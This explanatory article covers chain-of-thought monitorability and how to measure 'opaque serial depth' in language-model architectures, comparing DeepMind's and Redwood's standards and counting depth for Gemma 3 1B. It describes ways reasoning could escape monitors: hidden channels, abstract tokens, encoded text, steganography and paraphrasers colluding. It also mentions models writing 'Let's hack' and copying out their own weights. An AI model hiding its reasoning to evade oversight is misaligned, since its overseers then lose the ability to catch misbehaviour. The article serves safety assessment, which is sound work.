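# Hidden State That Bypasses the Sampled Token: Which Language-Model Architectures Keep a Limit on Unwritten Reasoning

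## How a language model's reasoning passes through its own text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Current models usually write out their working before they answer a hard question, and researchers call this working the chain of thought. People can read it but mostly can't read the numbers inside the network, so the chain of thought has become one of the main places to look for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the written working is also hard to do without, because one run of the network performs a limited number of steps in sequence and a longer calculation can continue only through the text. Several newer designs also let a calculation continue through hidden state that nobody reads. To tell whether a given design allows this, readers need to know how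 information moves inside a transformer.

### One forward pass

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the steps for GPT-style models in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The results pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from each position and the positions before it, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the position's existing vector. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. Software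 then picks one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text, so the next forward pass starts from a text one token longer.

In each layer, attention computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. For each position, it scores the query against the keys of that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and sums the corresponding values using those weights. Information therefore never flows from a later token to an earlier one.

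The keys and values of old tokens therefore never change, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this cache as a pair of matrices for each layer that grow with the text. The cache counts as hidden state, meaning vectors inside the model that are not text.

### The grid of layers and positions

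The grid below lays this out, with token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell lists its inputs.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | layer 2 of token 1 | layer 2 of tokens 1–2 | layer 2 of tokens 1–3; the model picks token 4 from here | layer 2 of tokens 1–4 |
| Layer 2 | layer 1 of token 1 | layer 1 of tokens 1–2 | layer 1 of tokens 1–3 | layer 1 of tokens 1–4 |
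| Layer 1 | input 1 | inputs 1–2 | inputs 1–3 | inputs 1–4 |
| Input | prompt text | prompt text | prompt text | the token picked above token 3 |

Hidden information moves up one layer at a time, either at the same position or to a later token. So in a model with 40 layers, a hidden path is at most 40 layers long, whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) develops this idea into a way to measure architectures.

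The only route from the top row back to the bottom is the sampled-token bottleneck, where the model's final vector yields a token and that token enters the next column as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that without the chain of thought, no information can pass from later layers to earlier ones.

The KV cache is not an exception, even though it is hidden, large and persists from one token to the next. A new token can use an old token's layer-20 entries only once it has reached layer 20 itself, and what it reads goes into layer 21, so the old entries add no sequential steps to its computation. The text also determines everything in the cache. If an operator deleted it, one forward pass over the same tokens would rebuild it, apart from rounding differences. All this depends on each layer reading only its own part of the cache.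 If early layers could read what late layers had stored, information could pass from late layers back to early ones without going through the text.

A modified cache can hold information that an ordinary one lacks. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a model with a recurrent KV cache that follows a ball under moving cups for over 100 swaps. When the researchers copied the cache from one game into another halfway through, 98% of the later answers switched to match the game the cache came from, so the cache evidently held the ball's position. With the recurrence turned off, accuracy fell to chance in every game.

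### A ball, five cups and 200 swaps

The same game shows what the grid means for a text model. A ball starts under one of five cups, someone swaps two cups at a time, and the model must say where the ball is after 200 swaps. Suppose each swap is one token, one layer can combine two pieces of information, and the model has six layers and must answer immediately.

The model can follow the ball one swap per layer, so six layers get about as far as the sixth swap. It can cover more swaps by combining them before locating the ball. Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the five cups, which the model can work out without knowing where the ball is. Layer 1 combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, all at the same time, layer 2 combines the pairs into fours, and each further layer doubles the number of swaps combined. Six layers cover 64 swaps this way, seven cover 128 and eight cover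 256. Two hundred swaps therefore need eight layers, so the six-layer model fails with either method.

Trained models do seem to find the doubling pattern. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then read out and overwrote their internal vectors to see how the models reached their answers. They consistently found the doubling pattern and found no evidence of one-by-one tracking. Some models first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, which is easy to compute and narrows down the answer. So we can't treat the number of layers as the number of reasoning steps, at least for tasks that split up this neatly.

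The number of cups also matters. Li, Guo and Andreas explain that a shell game with three cups reduces to two running counts, which a fixed number of layers can keep for a sequence of any length. The three-cup game is therefore a poor test of how much sequential work a model can do. Five is the smallest number of cups for which theorists expect no such shortcut.

When the same six-layer model is allowed to write, after each swap it writes the number of the cup that hides the ball. To write entry 137, it looks up entry 136 and swap 137 and combines them, which takes a few layers. It repeats this for every swap and so carries out 200 steps in sequence, but the hidden computation between two written numbers never passes through more than six layers. As Li, Liu and colleagues put it, writing a token back to the input resets the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

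They tested this with transformers that they trained from scratch on rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly near 20%, the same as guessing, but with one, shallow models solved the task. They scored the models on a chain of thought supplied to them, which they argue understates the models' ability. The extra training signal from the intermediate states does not explain the improvement, because control models that received those states as training targets but could not feed them back as input still did badly.

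*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a model can do this kind of tracking if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length. In principle, a 30-layer model can still track far more than 200 swaps, but training may not have taught it to do so. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described people in a line trading places and asked models which side of one person another ended up on. After ten swaps among three people, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, was right 52% of the time when it answered directly, about the same as chance, and 84% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o was right every time without being asked to reason.

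Writing lets a model get past the limit on its unwritten reasoning only if it writes enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of written steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while a number that grows in proportion to the input length adds real power on sequential problems. Current models still make mistakes on long sequences. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents with 1,000 room swaps each. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that with inputs of 512,000 tokens, leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, often did no better at cup swapping than naive guessing strategies. Thinking models had about 16,000 extra tokens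 to write in, probably too few to record the state after every swap.

### Bits per step and steps in a row

Many descriptions of the token as a bottleneck refer instead to how little information a token can carry. Zhu and colleagues put this at about 15 bits, enough to choose among some 33,000 tokens. A vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as many. The larger figure counts storage, so it is an upper limit on what the vector could convey, and we can infer little from it about what a trained model puts there.

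The amount of information each step passes on is independent of how many steps can follow one another. The KV cache passes on a lot, since a new token can draw on stored vectors from every earlier token at every layer, but it adds no layers to the hidden path. The cup game requires little information but many sequential steps. Its state is one of five positions, or about 2.3 bits, and each state depends on the one before. A hidden channel of only three bits, running from the top layer at one token to the bottom layer at the next, would let a small model follow the ball through any number of swaps without writing anything.

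A design reviewer should therefore ask where a hidden channel starts and ends before asking how wide it is. Width also matters, because a wider channel allows each unwritten step to be more complicated.

### The argument for reading the text

Korbak and colleagues, a large group with members at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, based the following argument for monitoring on this feature of the transformer.

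1. Hard tasks, including those behind the most severe harms, need long serial work.
2. In a transformer, long serial work must pass through the chain of thought.
3. People can understand the chain of thought.
4. A monitor that reads it can therefore catch at least some of the misbehaviour that takes hard thinking.

Harmful tasks may require serial reasoning because they require working memory. An AI system that plans a sophisticated cyberattack, or tries to copy out its own weights unnoticed, has to store intermediate results and build on them. Complexity theory lends some support to this argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty, as a problem that shallow circuits cannot solve if widely held conjectures are true, however much they compute in parallel. But Korbak and colleagues leave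 open whether the worst harms require this kind of serial reasoning. Some dangerous acts take little thought, and there will be more of them as people hand AI systems routine control of important things.

A model's reasoning is usually readable because the model learned from human writing to use words as people do. But the architecture doesn't prevent a model from giving tokens meanings of its own, and heavy training that rewards only correct answers may make the text less like ordinary English. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer.

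Even if all the premises hold, they guarantee only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The part that would reveal bad intentions may be short enough to fit inside a forward pass. Models have often written such intentions down anyway (Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack"), and monitors have caught them that way. But some of this writing may be habit rather than necessity, and models may one day stop doing it.

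Whether long serial work must pass through the text depends on the architecture, which the designer chooses. Adding ordinary layers lets a model do more before it has to write, but longer work must still pass through the text. A route back to the lower layers that skips the token could remove that requirement. The chain of thought could then stay in good English while leaving out most of the work.

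### Five features that open another route

- Recurrent layers pass a state from one token to the next within the same layer. A hidden path can then go right without going up, and its length can grow with the text. For some such layers, including Mamba and DeltaNet, a parallel method of computing the same result exists, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) accordingly rates the increase as moderate.
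- Repeated layers run several times before the model emits a token. If the whole stack runs *k* times, the climb between tokens is *k* times as long. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses this technique, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*.
- Hidden vectors fed back as input take the place of sampled words. The model's final vector enters the next step at the bottom of the stack, which is a direct way down.
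- Stored memory vectors outlast a single run. A model can read them, work on them and write them back, so the hidden work behind one stored item can keep growing across conversations.
- Hidden messages between agents carry vectors or cache entries from one model to another in place of text, and the receiving model can continue a calculation that nobody has seen written down.

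## Decide which points count as readable

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable nodes, so an assessor has to decide which nodes are readable before computing it. This choice can change the result by orders of magnitude. For example, when a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the longest hidden path is one forward pass if every token counts as readable, but runs through all 10,000 passes if none does.

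Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that interpretability has no precise technical definition that could settle which points count as readable. They offer two tests and expect assessors to use judgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a stricter standard in September 2026 and later issued it as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. This standard relies mainly on how a developer builds and trains the model.

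### Google DeepMind's two tests

The first test of whether people understand a node is whether they can answer questions about the computation by looking at it. A sampled token is already text, but an activation vector has to be translated. One tool for this is the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the final layer and lists the tokens the model would then predict. Checking that the text looks coherent is only a sanity check, since people may still be unable to answer questions about the computation from it.

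To run the test, experimenters build a task around a fact they already know and check whether a reader can recover it from the node. They might slip a hint into some prompts and ask the reader which ones, or ask which steps led the model to a correct answer. The reader is usually another language model standing in for a human. Wrong answers are hard to interpret because an understandable node may not contain the fact. Stress tests address this by using tasks that the model can do only by writing out its reasoning, so the information must be there. The experimenters then search for prompts that let the model do the task without a monitor detecting that information. In the studies that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models struggled to evade the monitor. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that models could learn to do so with enough fine-tuning, because transformers can in theory hide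 messages in ordinary-looking text.

A node passes the second test if training directly pushed it to imitate human writing, or to look good to human judges, and pushed it only weakly towards anything else. Imitation teaches a model to use words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank six cases by this test, with the reasoning of a model trained only by imitation and human feedback first and a transformer's ordinary activations last.

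This second argument isn't a guarantee either. People write about the results of experiments, for example, so a model trained on their text could pick up facts about physics that no person has worked out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think such effects are small enough to ignore.

### Redwood's four conditions

Redwood calls a readable node "natural-language-rooted" and calls the resulting measure NLS depth. A node has to meet these conditions:

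- Natural-language initialisation. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose, and so does the output of another model's readable nodes, which lets developers train one model on another's reasoning.
- No added output space. Virtually every possible output must be a token that got its meaning in pre-training, or one to which people have assigned a definite meaning, such as a marker for the end of a text.
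- No reinterpretation. The developer must not change the model so that it uses the tokens as some other type of data. A node can fail because of what happens downstream: if software samples several ordinary tokens and then averages their vectors, the tokens no longer count.
- No gradients passed back through the node. Training adjusts a network by working backwards from its error to find how a small change in each number would reduce it, and these slopes are called gradients. Sampling a token breaks the chain, because choosing one word from a list has no slope. If gradients did cross the node, training could nudge its contents towards whatever helps the next layer most, with no human meaning attached.

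Redwood thinks the gradient condition probably follows from the others but states it separately because violating it is such a likely way for a node to become unreadable. For example, images are already made of continuous numbers, so a developer could pass gradients through them without adding a new kind of output, and the images might then encode something quite different from what they show.

An assessor can check all four conditions from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. This is meant to let a developer decide, before spending the money, whether to train a model at all. DeepMind's question-answering test needs a trained model. Its training test could in principle be applied earlier, but someone would have to decide how much reinforcement learning is too much. Redwood avoids that decision by accepting any amount of ordinary post-training, including heavy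 penalties for long reasoning. As a result, NLS depth can't reflect any change in readability that post-training causes. Assessing new architectures may still require some judgement, mainly about reinterpretation.

### Where the standards agree and part

The table applies both standards to five cases. Where Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no verdict, it shows where their tests seem to lead.

| What passes from step to step | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood |
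|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text after reinforcement learning | Probably readable at present | Readable |
| Reasoning text that has become garbled | No verdict; tests point to unreadable | Readable |
| New tokens with no human meaning | No verdict; training test points to unreadable | Unreadable |
| Mixtures of token embeddings | Readable | Unreadable |
| Text trained to encode activations | No verdict; training test points to unreadable | Unreadable |

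Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards right answers, so it trains the text to help reach them as well as to imitate people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that pre-training still shapes the text more, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could reverse this. Under their approach, the text could therefore count as readable in one version of a model but not in another, and the measured depth could jump from one forward pass to thousands without any change to the architecture.

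Redwood counts the text as readable even when nobody can follow it, because NLS depth is meant to describe a model's design. Redwood also suspects that engineers will find it easier to keep text legible in a model that must reason through text. Since the standard doesn't measure legibility, an assessor who uses it should report legibility separately. A model trained on garbled reasoning from another qualifying model still meets the first condition. Redwood asks developers to disclose when they train on output from models with high NLS depth, since the new model might learn to hide messages in its text.

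### New tokens with no human meaning

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in a private vocabulary, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 tokens with random starting vectors and let the model write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before each answer.

The new tokens have no meaning at first, so training has to give them a use. The researchers place a worked solution in English before a string of abstract tokens. The abstract tokens can attend to the solution but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the abstract tokens. The model then learns to produce abstract strings from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good answers.

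Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 90.8% on 500 competition-style maths problems when trained to reason in abstract tokens, using an average of 144 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The same model trained to reason in English reached 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. On a harder science test, the scores were 50.5% with abstract tokens and 51.5% with English. Replacing the abstract tokens with meaningless pause tokens gave only 78.6% on the maths set, so the extra room to compute doesn't explain the result. The model evidently uses information in the order of the abstract tokens, because shuffling them lowered its score by 7.8 points, to below the 85.8% reached by a model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

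Redwood counts every abstract token as part of the hidden path because the tokens enlarge the output space. With the cap of 128, the path can be about 128 forward passes long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss the method, but the tokens fail the training test because they started with no human meaning and training then optimised them for usefulness.

It is not yet known whether the tokens pass the question-answering test. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the tokens give monitors something new to study, and they found that a few tokens are used most of the time, much as a few words are in natural language. That pattern is little help in working out what any token means. The researchers also recommend the method for settings where nobody needs to read the intermediate reasoning. Until someone can answer questions about the computation from the tokens, an assessor has no good reason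 to mark them as readable.

### Mixtures of tokens

The two standards give different results in this case. Normally, software samples one token and feeds its embedding, the vector that represents it, into the model. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that instead feeds in an average of many tokens' embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "add" 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. The result "corresponds to no single discrete token" (*Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, 2026).

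Brown-Cohen and colleagues count such mixtures as readable because the mixtures still consist of tokens and the model's training is unchanged. A mixture could in principle carry very many lines of reasoning at once, which would make it hard to read in practice. To address this concern, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite evidence from *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

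Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on competition maths with mixtures of tokens. At each step they compared the model's prediction from the mixture with its predictions from the most likely token alone and the second most likely alone. The mixture's prediction nearly matched the first and often differed from the second by close to the maximum possible. They also fixed some mixtures at 60% and 40%, choosing tokens that led in different directions, and followed both through the layers. Traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers, but the leading token dominated after that. Someone who read only the top token at each step would have missed little. Across eight benchmarks, three models scored between 2 and 6 points lower on average with mixtures than with ordinary sampling.

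Redwood excludes mixtures on principle. The model never received an averaged embedding during pre-training, and nothing in natural language corresponds to one. Even if the average exactly matched an existing token's embedding, it would represent a blend of plausible next words rather than one chosen word.

Wu and colleagues studied models that had never trained on mixtures, but developers have since begun training models on them. In *Multiplex Thinking*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) sample several tokens at each step, merge their embeddings and apply reinforcement learning to the whole process. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 50.7% of the problems from one 2023 maths contest, against 44.7% for the same model after equivalent training with ordinary tokens, and the method came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. These scores don't show how much the model reads beyond the leading token.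 However, DeepMind's premise that training is unchanged no longer holds here, because the new training rewards the model for any use it can make of the other tokens.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) reports that during such training, reasoning can degrade or start repeating when the model meets unfamiliar mixtures. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues got their best results by training with mixtures and then deploying the model with ordinary tokens. A model deployed that way passes sampled tokens from step to step, but an assessor who follows Redwood would still have to ask whether gradients flowed through the mixtures during training.

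DeepMind's verdict is reasonable for an unmodified model that uses mixtures only at inference, provided someone repeats the comparison by Wu and colleagues on that model. If training includes mixtures, Redwood's verdict is safer. An assessor who can't decide between the two can report both depths.

### Text that encodes activations

The most deceptive case is text that looks like plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction, yet the descriptions read as plausible accounts of what the activation represents and grew more informative over training.

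Using this to inspect a model adds no worrying hidden path. Redwood imagines a developer who builds it into the reasoning loop instead. Each step turns its final activations into a long passage of text, and the next step starts by turning that text back into activations. Every step then has English as its input and output. But if the passages are long enough to rebuild the activations almost perfectly, the model is passing hidden vectors to itself, and the developer could remove the text as an optimisation without changing the results.

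Redwood's ban on reinterpretation is mainly meant to close this kind of loophole. The design also fails DeepMind's training test, because training strongly rewards accurate reconstruction, which has nothing to do with human meaning. Its text could easily pass a quick check for coherence.

### What other definitions would cost

Redwood considered several simpler or stricter rules. The simplest would count any node as readable if only a few bits pass through it at a time, so nobody would have to judge the training recipe. But abstract tokens would then count as readable because they carry only about six bits each, which is still more than the cup game needs. A model could write the cup number in code after every swap, and the computed depth would remain one forward pass. A model could also cache thousands of bits in one large pass and release them a few at a time over the next several thousand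 passes, with almost no further computation. Redwood suggests limiting the total bits to a fixed fraction of the computation, though real-time robot control might need exceptions.

Redwood still sees a case for the rule, because feeding back whole vectors may become useful at a smaller training scale than abstract tokens do. A cap could also supplement the four conditions by excluding systems that emit thousands of tokens in one pass. But a tight cap might lead a model to pack hidden information into the few tokens it has.

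A ban on gradients alone would allow any form of output as long as training never passed gradients back through it. The ban is easy to state, but developers may come to update weights by methods that nobody calls backpropagation, and it's unclear how much it would reduce the appeal of hidden reasoning. It would also allow some token mixtures. In the simplest variant that Tang and colleagues describe, software samples the tokens and averages them evenly. Gradients can't pass through that step, but the model still receives an input unlike anything in pre-training.

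Requiring the reasoning to stay legible would catch garbled text. But it would also give developers a reason to train models to write clean-looking English, which could make the text less faithful or make unfaithfulness harder to notice. Developers also couldn't know a model's depth in advance, because nobody can predict how much correction its text will need. Redwood allows that a little pressure might keep drifting text in English without doing much harm, but weakly believes that the requirement is a bad idea. If the text also had to be honest, it would be even harder to judge whether it met the requirement.

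Paraphrase invariance measures whether the model does as well when someone rewords its reasoning. A rewording that keeps the meaning should do no harm if the model relies only on what the words mean to people, but it should destroy any code hidden in the choice of words. The score can also fall simply because the model has never seen text in the new style. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore point to an experiment by Fabien Roger (2025), who first lightly fine-tuned the model on both the original and the paraphrased reasoning.

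The results so far are mixed. Redwood cites a study in which rewording the reasoning moderately hurt performance, partly because it removed hedging words. It also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where a base model learned about as much from paraphrased reasoning as from the original. Developers can't predict from either result what a new model will do.

If paraphrasing were used as a safeguard in deployment, it would have to happen every few steps, since a model could otherwise reason in coded language for a long stretch and then state the result in plain words. Each rewrite invalidates the KV cache, which makes the model much more expensive to run. A weak paraphraser may leave hidden content in place, while a paraphraser strong enough to remove it may itself be misaligned and collude with the model. Paraphrase invariance also can't replace the ban on reinterpretation,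 because a developer could train a small model to encode arbitrary bits in sentences so that the bits survive any rewording.

These problems are a reason to prefer Redwood's four conditions for a decision made before training. Legibility and paraphrase tests are more useful after training, when they can check whether the model's text still fits the assumptions behind those conditions.

### A readable value is not an explanation

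In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) object to treating written reasoning as an account of how a model thinks. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time. The board has to hold whatever the person needs next, but the person can leave out the mental arithmetic in between and write in a private shorthand.

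Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs all the earlier numbers to compute the next one, but a list of them is not an explanation of how it got 42. Another version could write down only every second number and recompute the rest. A third could add ten to each number it writes, so that the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten when it reads them back.

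Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a node is a snapshot of part of a computation, but reply that language models imitate written human reasoning, so their text often lays out the steps. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure whether a model's text lays out its steps.

The skipped numbers are a less serious problem for an assessor than the added ten, because the model's depth limits the unwritten sequential work to at most one forward pass between two tokens. The added ten undermines the readability label. A paraphrase test would miss this code, because rewording "15" as "fifteen" would leave it intact. Asking a question with a known answer, such as what the fourth number in the sequence is, would reveal it.

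## Compute the longest hidden path in a standard transformer

By either standard, a hidden path in an ordinary transformer normally lasts at most one forward pass. The longest path leads to the last token the model writes, because that pass attends to the most earlier text. An assessor still has to work out how long that pass is.

Counting layers gives a rough answer, but nobody has defined a layer precisely enough to compare different architectures. A normalisation step could count as its own layer or as part of the one next to it, and an attention layer takes more sequential steps than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

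### Gates and depth

A circuit is a diagram that breaks a calculation into small operations called gates. Wires carry numbers from one gate to the next and never lead back to an earlier gate. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would also be the time the calculation took. Depth therefore measures sequential work, regardless of how much happens in parallel.

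The count depends on which operations a single gate can perform. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow operations on two numbers, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger of the two, and functions of one number, such as a square root or an exponential. Redwood allows any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. Both fix the precision, and a network that used many more bits than usual would need a different count.

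Gates take at most two inputs, so adding up a long list takes several rounds. The first round adds neighbouring pairs, the second adds the results in pairs, and so on. Adding *n* numbers this way takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. This is the same doubling that lets six layers cover 64 cup swaps. A sum of 1,000 numbers has a depth of 10, and a sum of a million has a depth of 20.

### The shallowest circuit of reasonable size

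Many circuits can compute the same function. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest one, so a developer can't change it just by rewriting the code. In symbols, for a network that computes the function *f*:

depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all allowed circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

The word "allowed" matters because a circuit could store the right output for every possible input and look up the answer. For an input of *n* bits, the depth of this lookup table grows only in proportion to *n*, although its size grows exponentially. If a model passes hidden vectors to itself for thousands of steps before it answers a short question, a lookup table for that model could be much shallower than the model, and the score would not reflect all the sequential work the model does.

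Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by requiring the circuit's size to be at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. They admit that other loopholes may exist and suggest that practical decisions might rely only on circuits that experts consider natural. Redwood instead sets a fixed cap of 10²⁶ gates, because a polynomial bound is meaningful only for a family of ever-larger networks, and an assessor has one model. Redwood estimates the cap is about a million times larger than current leading models need.

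Redwood also relaxes what it means to compute the same function. The circuit may round numbers differently or add them in another order. A shallower model trained to reach the same benchmark scores does not count, since it could behave differently on other inputs.

Nobody knows a practical way to search all the allowed circuits, so researchers find one circuit that computes the function and measure its depth. This gives an upper bound. The true depth can be lower than the bound but not higher, so any error is on the safe side for someone who wants to limit hidden reasoning. But a high bound is weak evidence that a model is deep, since a more careful count might lower it.

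### The search procedure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute the bound as follows:

1. Start at a readable node, such as an output token, and look at the operations that feed into it.
2. For each operation, add its own depth to the largest total among the operations that feed it.
3. Stop following a route when it reaches another readable node.
4. Repeat this for every readable node and report the largest total.

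An operation on each number separately costs 1, a sum of *n* numbers costs log₂ *n* rounded up, and merely rearranging numbers costs nothing.

The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1), adds the products (depth 2) and replaces a negative result with zero (depth 1), for a total depth of 4. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, for a depth of 3. The longest path is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 gates.

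### Gemma 3 1B, counted twice

Gemma 3 1B is a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Each position has a vector of 1,152 numbers. Attention runs as four parallel copies, called heads, with queries and keys of 256 numbers each. The feed-forward network widens the vector to 6,912 numbers before narrowing it again. In 22 layers, each position can attend only to a window of 512 tokens. The other four layers use global attention, which covers the whole context, up to 32,768 tokens.

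Both groups counted the gates by hand. The table breaks down one layer with a 512-token window. Normalising a vector means rescaling it so that its numbers have a standard overall size.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the incoming vector | 17 | 0 |
| Compute queries, keys and values | 12 | 10 |
| Normalise queries and keys, encode position, rescale | 17 | 0 |
| Score queries against keys | 9 | 9 |
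| Turn scores into weights | 11 | 3 |
| Sum the values | 10 | 10 |
| Combine the heads | 12 | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the existing vector | 18 | 3 |
| Normalise before the feed-forward network | 17 | 0 |
| Widen the vector | 12 | 10 |
| Apply a non-linear function and multiply | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow the vector | 14 | 13 |
| Normalise and add to the existing vector | 18 | 3 |
| Total for the layer | 169 | 73 |

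Most of DeepMind's entries follow directly from the rules. To compute a query, for example, the model multiplies 1,152 numbers by weights in parallel (1 step) and adds the products (11 steps). Normalising a vector of that length takes another sum of 1,152 numbers (11 steps) and six operations on single numbers.

A global layer has longer sums because it reads more tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens in the context, such a layer costs 151 + 2 log₂ *T* in DeepMind's count. The whole model then adds up like this:

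- Looking up the input token's vector costs 19, of which 18 is for choosing among 262,144 vocabulary entries.
- The 22 windowed layers cost 22 × 169 = 3,718.
- The four global layers cost 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ *T*) = 604 + 8 log₂ *T*.
- The final normalisation costs 17, and computing a score for every token in the vocabulary costs 12.

The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*. At 32,768 tokens, log₂ *T* is 15, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report a depth of 4,490.

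In Redwood's count, a global layer adds 79 to the path at the same context length, six more than a windowed layer. The input lookup adds nothing because it merges into the first gate of the next step. The output adds 32, including 21 for picking the highest-scoring token, a step that DeepMind's count leaves out. The total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

### Why the same model gets two numbers

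Normalisation accounts for most of the 96-gate difference between the two totals. The table rows that include it account for 81 of those gates. In DeepMind's count, the next step starts only after the model has normalised the vector. But normalising mostly means dividing the whole vector by one number, and dividing before a weighted sum gives the same result as dividing after it. Redwood's circuit therefore computes that number alongside the sum and divides later.

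Redwood also packs two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit value, which lets one gate handle four numbers in the first round of a sum. Its gates can compute any function of two values, so one gate can multiply by fixed weights, add, and apply a non-linear function. DeepMind's rules require a separate gate for each of these steps.

Both figures are upper bounds on the model's true depth, and someone may yet find a circuit shallower than 1,954. Redwood's rules are more permissive, so DeepMind's 4,490 is also a valid but looser bound under them. Neither figure counts reasoning steps. Most of the gates only add up long lists inside a layer, so a model with a depth of 4,490 can't follow a ball through 4,490 swaps one at a time.

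Depths can be compared only when they are calculated by the same method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind give a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, a ratio of 2.6. Redwood's approximate formula gives a similar ratio, 2.7, but a depth of only 5,332 for the 27B model. Comparing that figure with DeepMind's 4,490 for the 1B model would make the larger model seem only 1.2 times as deep.

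Redwood therefore asks developers with secret architectures to report their model's depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, calculating both with the same method and amount of optimisation. It also quotes an announcement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert this comparison into an absolute depth.

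### What makes a transformer deeper

Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise the depth of a standard transformer as O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)), where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the width of the vectors. The O notation describes how depth grows, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the depth, but doubling the context adds only a few gates per global layer. Gemma 3 1B's depth therefore increases by 48 gates, or about 1%, when the context grows from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

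Redwood's approximate formula includes the constants:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

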